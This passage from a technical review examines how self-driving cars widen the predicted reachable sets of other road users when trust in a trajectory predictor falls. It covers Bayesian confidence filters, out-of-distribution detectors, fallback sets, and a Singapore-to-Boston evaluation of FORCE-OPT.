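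For cars, a belief over two possibilities adds a fifth state variable to the usual four, which increases the computation and brings it close to the limit for grid solvers.

Trust can build slowly under the same calculation. In one example, a walker either goes nearly straight or moves at random, and the robot starts with a 10 per cent belief that the walker is going nearly straight. That belief reaches 90 per cent after 3.2 seconds if the walker goes perfectly straight. It takes 11.2 seconds if the walker keeps veering by about 15 degrees, which is close to the limit of what counts as likely under the model for someone going straight.

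### Drivers who respond to the car

The walking models assume that people ignore the robot. On a roundabout, a driver may slow down to let the self-driving car in, and a model in which nobody reacts will give this a low probability. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), Tian, Sun and colleagues therefore predict drivers with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses a path knowing that a follower will adapt to it. The car can't directly observe which role the other driver has taken, so it keeps a joint probability distribution over the role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20.

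At each step, the car averages over this belief to calculate the probability of many candidate trajectories for the next two seconds. It discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less. It then takes the highest and lowest controls in the remaining trajectories as the control bounds and loads a backward tube computed in advance for those bounds.

Averaging this way widens the bounds early. With 200 candidate trajectories, a very low β gives each one a probability of about 0.005. Once the belief in that low value passes 20 per cent, every candidate's averaged probability is above the 0.001 cut-off, so the bounds reach their full width even though the car still assigns most of its belief to the model.

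Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters for each kind of driver and counted how often the safety controller had to override the planner.

| Driver | Roundabout, full bounds | Roundabout, with β | Highway, full bounds | Highway, with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores it (distracted) | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

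With the distracted driver, overrides were almost as frequent as with full bounds, as they should be when the model is useless. None of these 20 encounters ended in a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

Removing either half of the method made it perform worse. Without β, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of encounters. With β but without the game, the override rate for a cooperative driver on the roundabout was 24.7, slightly worse than with full bounds, because the model could not account for the driver giving way and confidence stayed low throughout. A confidence filter measures only the mismatch between forecast and behaviour, so if the model is poor, the sets stay wide even for drivers who are doing nothing unusual.

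### Widening a neural predictor's control bounds

A neural predictor has no value function Q to multiply by β. Nakamura and Bansal instead divide the covariance of the predicted controls by β, which lies between a chosen minimum and 1:

u ~ N(μ, Σ/β)

At β = 1, the forecast is unchanged. At the minimum β of 0.03, its standard deviations are 5.8 times as large. The filter assigns a probability to each of these two values, starting at 50 per cent each, and the car uses their probability-weighted average. The researchers tuned the minimum by hand on the same U-turn and stop-sign scenes they then used to test the method, so it may not suit other traffic.

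Every change in β changes the control bounds, and with them the forward reachable tube, which takes too long to recompute while driving. If the car stores only a few tubes in advance, the width jumps from one stored value to the next. Nakamura and Bansal instead solve one larger problem offline, treating the control bounds as extra state variables that stay constant along each trajectory. The solution is called a parameter-conditioned tube, and the car uses it to look up the tube for its current bounds.

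The state includes the other car's position, heading and speed, its starting speed, and the upper and lower limits on both controls at the beginning and end of the three seconds. The limits change linearly in between, so if the permitted acceleration is within 0.1 m/s² of the forecast at the start and within 0.5 m/s² at the end, it is within 0.3 m/s² halfway through. Because the problem has 14 dimensions, *DeepReach* solves it with a neural network instead of a grid. Looking up a set in the trained network works only for limits within the range used in training.

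Even at full widening, the bounds are narrow. Nakamura and Bansal keep the central 7.5 per cent of the distribution, which then extends 0.54 of the original standard deviation either side of the mean. That range contains only 41 per cent of the controls the predictor originally expected.

The tube is still large because the reachability calculation includes the case where the driver holds the most extreme control for all three seconds. If the original standard deviation is 1 m/s², a steady acceleration of 0.54 m/s² moves the car 2.4 metres from its predicted position, so the set is 4.9 metres long instead of 0.85. If the acceleration varied independently every half second, much of the variation would cancel out. The position would have a standard deviation of only 2.1 metres, and the same set would contain about 75 per cent of final positions.

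Steering adds more. If the turn rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 rad/s, a car at 10 m/s can end up 7.2 metres to either side at full widening, compared with 1.3 metres at full confidence.

These widths still depend on the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty. In the example with a forecast of zero acceleration and a standard deviation of a third of a m/s², the bounds are only 0.18 m/s² either way, even when the filter's confidence in the predictor is at zero and the set is fully widened. The driver who accelerates at 2.7 m/s² is far outside them.

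The minimum value of β also affects how quickly confidence recovers. In Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn scene, confidence fell equally sharply for every minimum they tried, but it recovered later when the minimum was higher. This follows from the update rule. For two controls, each observation that exactly matches the forecast multiplies the odds of low confidence by the minimum. A minimum of 0.03 cuts the odds to 3% of their previous value each time, while a minimum of 0.3 cuts them to 30%.

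Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, apply a similar filter to a neural network that predicts acceleration. They multiply the standard deviations by β, so in their paper a larger β means less trust. The car first looks up a backward set that allows the other driver a fixed range of controls. It uses the network only if this set cannot rule out a collision, so a bad forecast cannot cause a warning when the set has already ruled out a collision.

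Wang and colleagues then calculate the probability of a collision, and the car reacts if it exceeds a threshold. Widening the prediction can lower this probability and so make the car less likely to react. Suppose the self-driving car will occupy a 4-metre stretch of road centred on the other car's predicted position. Doubling the standard deviation of that prediction from 2 to 4 metres lowers the probability that the other car is there from 68 to 38 per cent. If the stretch is centred 8 metres away, the same change raises the probability from 0.1 to 6 per cent.

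### The filter applied to positions

Chakraborty and colleagues use the filter in FORCE-OPT to compare predicted and observed positions. They divide the covariances, which calibration has already enlarged, by a β of either 0.3 or 1. With a single two-dimensional normal distribution, let D be the distance between the predicted and observed positions, in calibrated standard deviations. Each observation multiplies the odds of 0.3 against 1 by

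0.3 × e^(0.35 D²)

The factor includes 0.3 because the wider distribution is lower at its centre, and the exponential grows with D because that distribution falls off more slowly. For an error of three standard deviations, D² is 9 and the factor is 7. If the car starts with even odds between the two values of β, its belief in the low value rises to 7/8, or 0.875. The mean of β is then 0.875 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.39, so the area of the set grows by a factor of 1/0.39, or 2.6.

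| Error D | D² | Belief in β = 0.3 | Mean β | Area multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 3.4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.875 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 3.2 |

Values of D² below about 3.4 raise trust, and larger values lower it. Even if the calibrated distribution is exactly right, 18 per cent of observations will exceed that level and lower trust. The set for a newly detected vehicle also starts wider than the calibrated one, because the even prior gives a mean β of 0.65.

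Calibrating first makes the filter less sensitive. With five modes, calibration multiplied the variances at the first prediction step by 1.92. If the filter uses that step, the error must exceed about 2.6 of the predictor's uncalibrated standard deviations before trust falls. The lower sensitivity keeps ordinary overconfidence from constantly triggering the filter, but it also hides small, early signs of unusual behaviour.

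Averaging β gives a smaller set than the belief justifies. Suppose there is an 87.5 per cent chance that the wide distribution is right and a 12.5 per cent chance that the narrow one is. A circle that holds 95 per cent of the combined probability then has 3.2 times the area of the narrow distribution's 95 per cent circle, but a circle calculated from the mean β of 0.39 has only 2.6 times that area. Tian and colleagues avoid this underestimate by averaging the probabilities of trajectories instead.

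### How past good behaviour delays the response

The table assumes even odds, but most drivers behave normally for a while before they do anything unusual. Suppose the filter has made 20 ordinary observations with D² = 2, the average when the distribution is right. Each multiplies the odds of low confidence by 0.60, so they fall to about 1 in 24,000. A three-standard-deviation observation multiplies them by only 7, so it takes six in a row to make low confidence the more likely explanation.

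A reset shortens this delay. Before each update, Nakamura and Bansal mix a small share ε of the original prior back into the belief:

belief before the update = (1 − ε) × previous belief + ε × original prior

They credit this step to a 2020 paper by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues on the walking-person filter. Fisac and colleagues had already used a similar smoothing step, reasoning that a model may fit a person well at one moment and badly at the next. With ε = 0.05, the belief in low confidence never falls far below 4 per cent in the example, and two surprises are enough to widen the set.

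| Surprises in a row | Belief in β = 0.3, no reset | Length multiplied by | Belief in β = 0.3, 5% reset | Length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00004 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

The nuScenes recordings that FORCE-OPT uses give positions every half second, so six surprises take three seconds and two take one. The reset therefore widens the set two seconds sooner, which is 20 metres of travel at 10 m/s. In ordinary traffic, the reset lengthens the set by about 1 per cent. A single false alarm from a sensor briefly lengthens it by 13 per cent.

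It is unclear whether FORCE-OPT has a reset. Chakraborty and colleagues say they adopt Nakamura and Bansal's update, but the equation they print carries the old belief forward unchanged. If their software follows the equation, it responds slowly when a driver who has behaved predictably for a long time stops doing so.

The car can also forget old observations by using only recent ones. Wang and colleagues calculate the likelihood of the last few steps, typically two, and multiply it by the previous belief. But with two steps, the formula as printed counts each observation twice and discards none. Ordinary steps and surprises both carry double weight, so it still takes about six surprises to outweigh 20 ordinary steps.

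### How far the set can grow

In FORCE-OPT, β never falls below 0.3, so an ellipse can grow to at most 1/√0.3, or 1.83, times its calibrated length and width. A circle with a radius of 3 metres can grow to a radius of at most 5.5 metres. If the other driver is heading for a point 10 metres from the forecast, the set will miss that point, however many unexpected movements the filter has processed.

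The filter also cannot restore the rare left turn that the optimisation dropped, because restoring it took a 51-fold increase in variance and the filter provides at most a 3.3-fold increase.

Worse, a driver who makes that turn can increase the filter's confidence estimate for the predictor. Suppose the predictor has a left-turn mode with a weight of 3 per cent, and the driver's car appears exactly at its centre. The weight applies equally to β = 0.3 and β = 1, so it cancels out when the filter compares them. The exact match then counts as evidence that the predictor places its modes accurately, and the odds of low confidence fall to 0.3 times their previous value, even though the set leaves out the mode the driver chose. The self-driving car then depends on the predictor giving the turn more weight in its next forecast.

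Lowering the minimum β lets the set grow more, but the filter then responds only to larger errors. For a two-dimensional normal distribution and a minimum of 0.03, the set can grow to 5.8 times its original length and width, but D² must exceed 7.2 before trust starts to fall, compared with 3.4 for a minimum of 0.3. This is because, with only two values of β, a moderate error fits the narrow distribution better than a very wide one. Adding values in between would let the filter respond to smaller errors. Fisac and colleagues' filter does this with about ten values.

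### Learning one driver's control bounds

Yang and colleagues use an ellipse of control bounds that grows with the driver's observed accelerations, so they don't have to decide how far to trust a predictor. They deliberately start with a narrow range, 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² sideways. At 0.2 m/s², a car can deviate by only 0.9 metres in three seconds. One observation of braking at 4 m/s² increases that to 18 metres on the braking side, however well the driver behaved before.

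A single bad measurement can change the bound, because the bound responds to individual observations. If each speed reading has a typical error of 0.1 m/s, the acceleration calculated from two successive readings, taken 0.08 seconds apart, has a typical error of 1.8 m/s², nine times the starting bound. Yang and colleagues therefore smooth the measurements with a Kalman filter, which combines each reading with a forecast of the vehicle's motion.

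Because the ellipse never shrinks, noise that gets through the smoothing makes the car permanently more cautious towards that vehicle. In a simulated highway test, increasing the noise covariance tenfold cut the car's average speed from 19.3 to 15.9 m/s. A version that assumed accelerations of up to 3 m/s² from the start averaged 15.8 m/s with normal noise, so the extra noise removed most of the benefit of learning.

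The planner prepares a main path, based on a forecast that other cars hold their speed, and a backup path that avoids their reachable sets. The two paths must match for the first five steps, or 0.4 seconds, so the car can still switch to the backup after following the shared part. In 33 simulated runs of one highway cut-in, this planner had no collisions, while a version that used constant-speed forecasts for both paths collided in 27 per cent of runs.

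The second path seems to account for much of the planner's speed. An earlier planner that used the same learned sets without a separate backup also avoided every collision, but it averaged only 14.3 m/s, slower than the version with fixed 3 m/s² bounds. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier planner also used a different optimisation method.

The mathematical guarantee is of limited use in an emergency because it holds only if the other driver's accelerations stay inside the current ellipse for the whole planning horizon, which is four seconds in these tests. If an acceleration falls outside the ellipse during that time, the ellipse grows and the guarantee no longer covers the existing backup path. The car must then find a new path that avoids the larger set, and such a path may not exist.

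### Why the set widens only after the surprise

All these methods rely on what the driver has already done. As long as the driver's movements match the forecast, Bayes' rule raises the car's confidence in the predictor, even if the driver is about to do something absent from the predictor's training data. An ellipse of past accelerations likewise contains no information about the next manoeuvre.

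How soon evidence of a failing predictor appears depends on what the filter measures. When a driver accelerates at 2.7 m/s² but the predictor forecasts a steady speed, the car is only 0.34 metres ahead of its forecast position after half a second. With a calibrated standard deviation of 0.3 metres at that step, D² is 1.3, and a position filter like FORCE-OPT's raises its confidence in the predictor. If the next forecast again holds the car's new speed constant, the next half-second error is another 0.34 metres, and the filter may never react.

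The three-second forecast would be wrong by 12 metres, which any filter would detect, but the car would have to wait three seconds to measure that error. A filter on controls detects the failure sooner, because the acceleration is already eight standard deviations from the forecast, given a standard deviation of a third of a m/s². However, this filter is sensitive to noise, because acceleration has to be calculated from differences between speed measurements.

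The predictor also learns from new observations. In Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn scene, its forecasts improved as the turn progressed, and confidence in them returned. A filter is therefore most useful between the first odd movement and the point when the forecasts become accurate again. In a slow manoeuvre that starts from rest, this period can be long enough for the car to brake.

A red light leaves less time. Suppose a driver approaches the stop line at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Whether the driver plans to stop at the last moment or run the light, the approach can look identical until 12.5 metres before the line, which leaves 1.25 seconds. If the predictor assumes gentler braking at 2 m/s², it predicts that the driver will start slowing down 25 metres before the line, so the filter has up to 2.5 seconds to detect the absence of braking. With half-second observations and a reset,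 two clear surprises would use up one second of that time.

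## How can the car tell that its predictor is out of distribution, and what takes over?

A confidence filter has to wait to compare a forecast with what the driver did next. An out-of-distribution detector uses the predictor's input or internal signals, so it can raise an alarm as soon as the predictor makes the forecast. The detector helps most when the whole scene is unfamiliar, such as a snowy road in a new city. It helps less when a single driver behaves unusually, because much of the input is the driver's recent track, and the track of someone about to run a red light can look ordinary.

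### Disagreement among ten networks

A car can detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing the forecasts of several networks trained on the same data. The forecasts are usually similar for inputs like those in the training data and diverge for others. *Out-of-Distribution Runtime Adaptation with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) uses ten small networks to predict where a pedestrian will go. Each network takes the pedestrian's last 14 positions, which cover about 0.6 seconds, and returns the next position, 1/24 of a second later. The system makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in as inputs.

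If p_i is the forecast of network i and m is the average of all ten, the covariance matrix of the forecasts is

Σ = (1/9) × the sum over the ten networks of (p_i − m)(p_i − m)ᵀ

The score is the largest singular value of Σ, which is the variance of the forecasts in the direction where they differ most. Suppose the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.12 metres across the road and 0.05 metres along it, with no correlation between the two directions. The singular values are 0.0144 and 0.0025, so the score is 0.0144.

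To set the threshold, Contreras and colleagues held out one random moment from each of 100 walks, sorted their scores, and chose the 97th, which was 0.012. The example above would therefore count as out of distribution. Taking only one moment per walk keeps the calibration cases independent.

The system is called OOD-MPC, after model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan over the next few seconds. It runs the detector every five steps, or about every 0.2 seconds. The car plans around the predicted path while the detector's score is below the threshold, and switches to a worst-case set when the score exceeds it.

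### What the threshold promises

If a new pedestrian behaves like those in the recordings, their score has about a 4 in 101 (4 per cent) chance of exceeding the 97th calibration score. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour, but it doesn't indicate how many unfamiliar cases the detector catches, because the calibration set contains none. A detector that drew a random score each time, regardless of the input, would meet the same guarantee and catch only 4 per cent of unfamiliar cases.

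The catch rate depends on whether the networks disagree. If none of the ten was trained on examples of people turning back halfway across a road, all ten may confidently predict that everyone keeps walking. Contreras and colleagues mention the extreme case of linear predictors, which are all identical when trained to their optimum and so never disagree.

In the test, a simulated pedestrian crossed normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car at 4.5 m/s. Over ten runs, the detector flagged 210 of the 230 checks made after this change (91.3 per cent). The 20 it missed were the first two in each run. The third check came almost 0.6 seconds after the change, which is about how long the 14-position input takes to fill with the new behaviour. A car at 10 m/s travels nearly 6 metres in that time.

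A pedestrian running at the car is also easy to detect, since the pedestrians in the training data walked at about 1.1 m/s on average. Someone who hesitates or drifts off the crossing would probably produce a weaker signal.

The detector raised 12 false alarms in 270 checks of normal walking, a rate of 4.4 per cent. At five checks a second, that is roughly one false alarm every five seconds for each pedestrian. The rate also depends on which calibration cases happen to be chosen. With 100 calibration cases, about one set in 27 gives a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 8 per cent.

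### A score from the predictor's gradients

De Vita and colleagues add a detector to an existing predictor without changing its forecasts. They keep the predictor's encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and train a new output stage to forecast the second half of the recorded history from the first half. The car has already recorded the second half, so it can calculate the forecast's loss L immediately.

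The score is the size of the gradient of this loss:

S = ‖∂L/∂h‖

Here h is the input to the last layer of the new stage. A large gradient means a small change in h would change the loss a lot.

A simplified example suggests why the gradient can be more informative than the loss: it is large when a forecast was confident and wrong. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a forecast error e, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ, apart from a constant, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size e/σ². An error of 1 metre with σ = 0.5 and an error of 4 metres with σ = 2 are both two standard deviations. The more confident forecast, with σ = 0.5, has the lower loss, at 1.3 against 2.7, but its gradient is four times as large.

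De Vita and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give an AUROC of 50 per cent.

| Cases to detect | Gradient score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| New cities, rain, sleet and snow | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Right turns, removed from training | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Left turns, removed from training | 70.3% | 55.2% |
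| Fast driving, removed from training | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Crash in one second, simulated merge | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Crash in one second, simulated junction | 96.1% | 67.9% |
| Crash in one second, simulated roundabout | 95.8% | 91.1% |

For new cities and weather, the best alternative to the gradient score fits a Gaussian mixture to the predictor's internal representations. Using the loss itself as the score gave only 51.0 per cent in those conditions. The gradient score takes just 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute.

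An AUROC of 71 per cent is still low for a safety system. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 4 per cent of familiar scenes would catch only about 17 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A threshold that catches 91 per cent of unfamiliar scenes would also flag about 71 per cent of familiar ones.

The tests that removed manoeuvres from the training data have a more serious problem, because unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than familiar ones. An alarm triggered by high scores would miss these cases, and the car cannot predict whether an unfamiliar case will raise or lower the score. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much of the data.

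The simulated crashes were much easier to detect. The detector had trained on 10,000 collision-free episodes, so behaviour that led to a crash was also unfamiliar. On real roads, behaviour is often unfamiliar but harmless, or familiar but dangerous.

### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous errors

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the cart's motion became very unlike the training data but the controller still kept the pole upright, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity would have stopped a working system.

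A wrong forecast can be harmless. If a predictor expects another car to stay in its lane, the error is dangerous when that car turns into the self-driving car's path, but not when it turns the other way and leaves the road ahead clearer. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones by measuring them in terms of the planner's cost, a number that rises when, for example, another vehicle comes close.

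Their detector draws M possible futures from the predictor and calculates the planner's cost for each. It raises an alarm if the cost that the car then observes is higher than all but n of the predicted costs. Farid and colleagues define a failure as an observed cost in the top share p of the predicted distribution. The probability of a false alarm is then at most

Σ from i = 0 to n of C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M − i)

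where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from M. With p = 0.05 and n = 0, 59 samples bring this below 5 per cent. But the bound on missed failures is one minus the same sum, or 95 per cent. Allowing n = 6 reduces it to 2.7 per cent and raises the bound on false alarms to 97.3 per cent, so the theory can give a useful limit on only one of the two.

In practice, both of the detector's rates were fairly low. The researchers labelled 2,568 forecasts by hand and judged 3.5 per cent to contain a dangerous error. The table gives each detector's rates at the setting that worked best on the same data, which probably makes all of the detectors look better than they are.

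| What the detector measures | AUROC | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cost against predicted costs | 94.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 86.4% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Whether a hostile driver could cause a collision | 86.2% | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the observed motion | 69.3% | 45.9% | 24.5% |

Two older tests for shifts in cost scored 93.2 and 91.2 per cent, so most of the advantage seems to come from measuring cost, whichever test is used. The confidence filter updates β from the same kind of likelihood that the likelihood detector used with poor results, so it will often widen the set of a driver whose surprising behaviour poses no threat. This does little harm if the wider set is still clear of the planned path, but a hard switch to a worst-case set could stop the car.

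The cost test reacts only after the cost has risen, so it is delayed, as the confidence filter is. Its guarantee also depends on how well the top 5 per cent of predicted costs matches what people consider dangerous. When Farid and colleagues set the detector to miss at most 5 per cent of failures, it missed 13.9 per cent of those they labelled by hand.

Lin and colleagues' monitor forecasts the car's smallest distance to any obstacle over the next five steps and subtracts the distance the car must keep. It raises an alarm if this predicted margin is smaller than a threshold, which is based on how much past forecasts overestimated the margin. In one test, a simulated race car had to stay 5.4 metres from other vehicles, so a forecast smallest distance of 8 metres would leave a margin of 2.6 metres. That margin would not trigger an alarm if the threshold were 2 metres, but it would if recent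 errors had raised the threshold to 3 metres.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the threshold, so it guarantees only long-run average coverage. At the settings Lin and colleagues used, average coverage over T steps can fall short of the 90 per cent target by up to 21/T. For a run of 200 steps, the longest in their tests with a small model car, the guaranteed average coverage is 79.5 per cent.

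Lin and colleagues' monitor also retrains its predictor on cases with large errors, to keep the threshold from becoming too conservative. With five of the car's 21 LiDAR rays missing, a fixed conformal threshold caught 56 per cent of upcoming collisions. They report that their full method caught more collisions than the alternatives in nearly all settings.

A learned safety monitor can also go out of distribution. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) predicts safety directly from camera images and finds that a monitor with fixed weights raises more false alarms when conditions change. The paper therefore adapts the monitor during use, without labelled data.

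### What takes over

Chakraborty and colleagues test two possible fallbacks for FORCE-OPT, each with a switch at β = 0.75. One is the comparison method that computes a separate reachable set for each predicted mode, with control bounds of three standard deviations. The other is a full worst-case reachable set.

The fallback with predicted bounds still relies on the model whose failure triggered it. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 1/3 m/s², the driver who accelerates at 2.7 m/s² can also leave the fallback's reachable set. However, the fallback keeps the rare manoeuvres that FORCE-OPT's optimisation drops.

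The threshold also triggers the fallback for road users who have done nothing unusual. The filter gives each newly detected road user a mean β of 0.65, which is already below the threshold of 0.75. An average-sized error at the next observation raises β only to 0.74, so leaving the fallback often takes two observations, or one second in the nuScenes data. This caution is reasonable, but it means that a fallback doesn't always indicate a failing predictor.

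Each check takes longer when the fallback takes over. FORCE-OPT takes 0.023 seconds per check with belief-based widening, 0.079 seconds with the full worst-case set, and 0.210 seconds with predicted control bounds. A car that checks its plan ten times a second would miss its 0.1-second deadline with predicted control bounds. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that a reachability check that finishes late can no longer assure safety.

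OOD-MPC uses a simpler fallback, a disc around the pedestrian whose radius grows at 4.5 m/s, a speed most people can reach only by running. The disc allows for movement in any direction and instant turns, so it needs no predictor or model of how people walk. If someone is standing in the middle of the simulated road, the disc covers its full 7.2-metre width after 0.8 seconds. That makes it hard to pass anyone, and in Contreras and colleagues' simulations a car that always used the disc never reached its goal. The system also treats all unfamiliar behaviour alike, so a pedestrian who stops to pick something up gets the same disc as one who runs at the car.

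### Hard switching and gradual widening

Gradual widening starts sooner than a switch at a fixed threshold. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent reset, a single surprise of three standard deviations lengthened the set by 13 per cent but left β at about 0.78. A switch at 0.75 would happen only after the second surprise, half a second later. Without the reset, the switch would take five surprises, or 2.5 seconds.

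A hard switch to a full worst-case set makes up for the delay because that set is much larger and includes the manoeuvres that widening cannot restore.

The jump in size can make the car's driving erratic. Just above the threshold, a calibrated circle that was 6 metres across has grown to about 6.9 metres. Just below it, the car uses a worst-case set, which was 35.5 metres long in the first worked example. A slightly larger forecast error can therefore turn a safe plan into an unsafe one, and if β hovers around the 0.75 threshold, the car may alternate between braking and driving on.

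The filter's memory reduces this flicker. After two surprising observations, β takes four ordinary ones, or two seconds, to rise above 0.75 again. OOD-MPC's detector has no such memory, and in one simulation it wrongly switched to the disc and then back. Contreras and colleagues suggest a statistical test that ignores isolated high scores. Requiring two high scores in a row would have a similar effect but add another 0.2 seconds of delay. It would remove fewer false alarms than if they occurred independently, because successive inputs share nine of their 14 positions and tend to trigger false alarms together.

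Engineers can also set separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback, such as 0.75 and 0.85. The car then stays cautious for longer after each alarm, including false alarms.

### Whether a safe manoeuvre is left

A larger reachable set protects the car only if the car can still avoid it. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can brake at 4 m/s², and a pedestrian ahead may run towards it at 4.5 m/s. The car needs 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres to stop, and the pedestrian can cover 11.25 metres in that time. If we ignore the sizes of the car and the pedestrian, the car can stop outside the pedestrian's reachable set only if the gap is at least 23.75 metres when the car switches to the larger set. With a gap of 15 metres, the two could meet after 1.25 seconds, with the car still moving at 5 m/s.

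Gradual widening can run into the same problem, but it gives the car a chance to slow down before the set reaches its full size. The car can also keep an escape ready at all times. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), which deals with failures in a robot's perception, adjusts the normal plan as little as possible while ensuring that the robot can always fall back to a safe recovery state. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car accepts a new path only if that path leaves a fail-safe manoeuvre for the next planning step.

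The stored manoeuvre helps only if it is also safe against the worst-case set that takes over, and a stop that avoids the predictor's narrower set may not be. Checking the manoeuvre against the worst-case set from the start solves this, but the car must then keep the larger distance even while it is using the predictor. It must also allow for the detector's delay of 0.6 seconds, during which the car and a running pedestrian together close another 8.7 metres. This raises the required gap from 23.75 to about 32 metres. A car that keeps 32 metres from every pedestrian in its path loses much of the benefit the predictor was meant to provide.

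*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) requires a fallback path to end where the robot can stay indefinitely, which would rule out stopping a car on a railway crossing.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out what a robot should do when none of its candidate actions passes the safety check. The robot first tries a safe stop, then backs up to the last position where it had a safe action, then searches again with more candidates, and finally asks a human operator to take over. The method assumes that a safe stop is always available, but the car with the 15-metre gap cannot stop safely, and a car in traffic can seldom back up. The paper also argues that developers should report how often a robot uses these fallbacks as well as how often it collides, because a robot that avoids collisions only by constantly stopping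 is of little use.

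## Do widened sets catch more unsafe plans in recorded driving?

Open-loop tests score reachable sets on recorded driving, without letting the car act on them. Chakraborty and colleagues tested FORCE-OPT this way, with a predictor trained in one city and used in another. In the unfamiliar city, widening the sets caught more unsafe plans than calibration alone, but the gain probably comes from only a few cases.

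### A Singapore predictor in Boston

The test uses nuScenes, a dataset of about 15 hours of driving in Singapore and Boston. The researchers trained a predictor called AutoBots on Singapore recordings and tested it on other recordings from both cities. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, so changing cities looks like a large shift.

All the recorded driving was safe, so the researchers created the unsafe plans. They looked for places where the recording car's path met another vehicle's, then changed the car's timing so that both would arrive together. Suppose the car is 25 metres from the meeting point, travelling at 10 m/s, and the other vehicle will get there in 2 seconds. At that speed the car arrives half a second after the other vehicle, but if it accelerates at 2.5 m/s², they collide. An optimisation program found such timings within the car's physical limits, while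 the other vehicle kept to its recorded path. The original drives served as the safe plans.

One comparison method, by Lindemann and colleagues, draws a calibrated disc around the most likely forecast and ignores the other modes. The "predicted bounds" method uses separate control bounds for each mode. Chakraborty and colleagues published these results in July 2025.

| Method | Coverage, Singapore | Coverage, Boston | False negatives, Singapore | False negatives, Boston | False positives, Singapore | False positives, Boston |
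|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated 99% ellipses | 54.76% | 62.85% | 33.33% | 51.85% | 1.19% | 1.18% |
| Nakamura and Bansal | 86.84% | 88.99% | 36.36% | 55.56% | 7.33% | 7.27% |
| Lindemann and colleagues | 89.50% | 88.02% | 0% | 9.26% | 31.12% | 36.38% |
| FORCE-OPT | 89.95% | 90.06% | 3.03% | 12.96% | 8.62% | 5.22% |
| FORCE-OPT with confidence filter | 93.94% | 93.57% | 0% | 7.41% | 15.57% | 9.16% |
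| FORCE-OPT with predicted-bounds fallback | 94.90% | 95.07% | 0% | 3.70% | 13.35% | 9.85% |
| FORCE-OPT with worst-case fallback | 96.01% | 96.06% | 0% | 0% | 24.43% | 21.15% |
| Predicted bounds alone | 97.40% | 97.45% | 0% | 3.70% | 19.68% | 17.08% |
| Worst-case set alone | 99.53% | 99.46% | 0% | 0% | 43.73% | 45.42% |

Most of the improvement comes from calibration, before any widening. The uncalibrated ellipses missed half the unsafe plans in Boston, while FORCE-OPT's calibrated sets missed 13 per cent. The filter and the two fallbacks reduced the share missed further but caused more false alarms.

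The predicted-bounds fallback seems to offer the best trade-off in Boston. It missed the same share of unsafe plans as using predicted bounds all the time, but raised 42 per cent fewer false alarms. The worst-case fallback missed no unsafe plans and raised fewer than half as many false alarms as using the worst-case set all the time, but it still flagged one safe plan in five.

The extra false alarms matter because unsafe plans are rare. If 10 of 10,000 plans are unsafe, as in the earlier example, FORCE-OPT catches 8.7 of them on average and raises 521 false alarms. With the filter added, it catches 9.3 and raises 915 false alarms, or about 700 more false alarms for each extra unsafe plan caught. The ratio is about 500 for the predicted-bounds fallback and 1,200 for the worst-case fallback.

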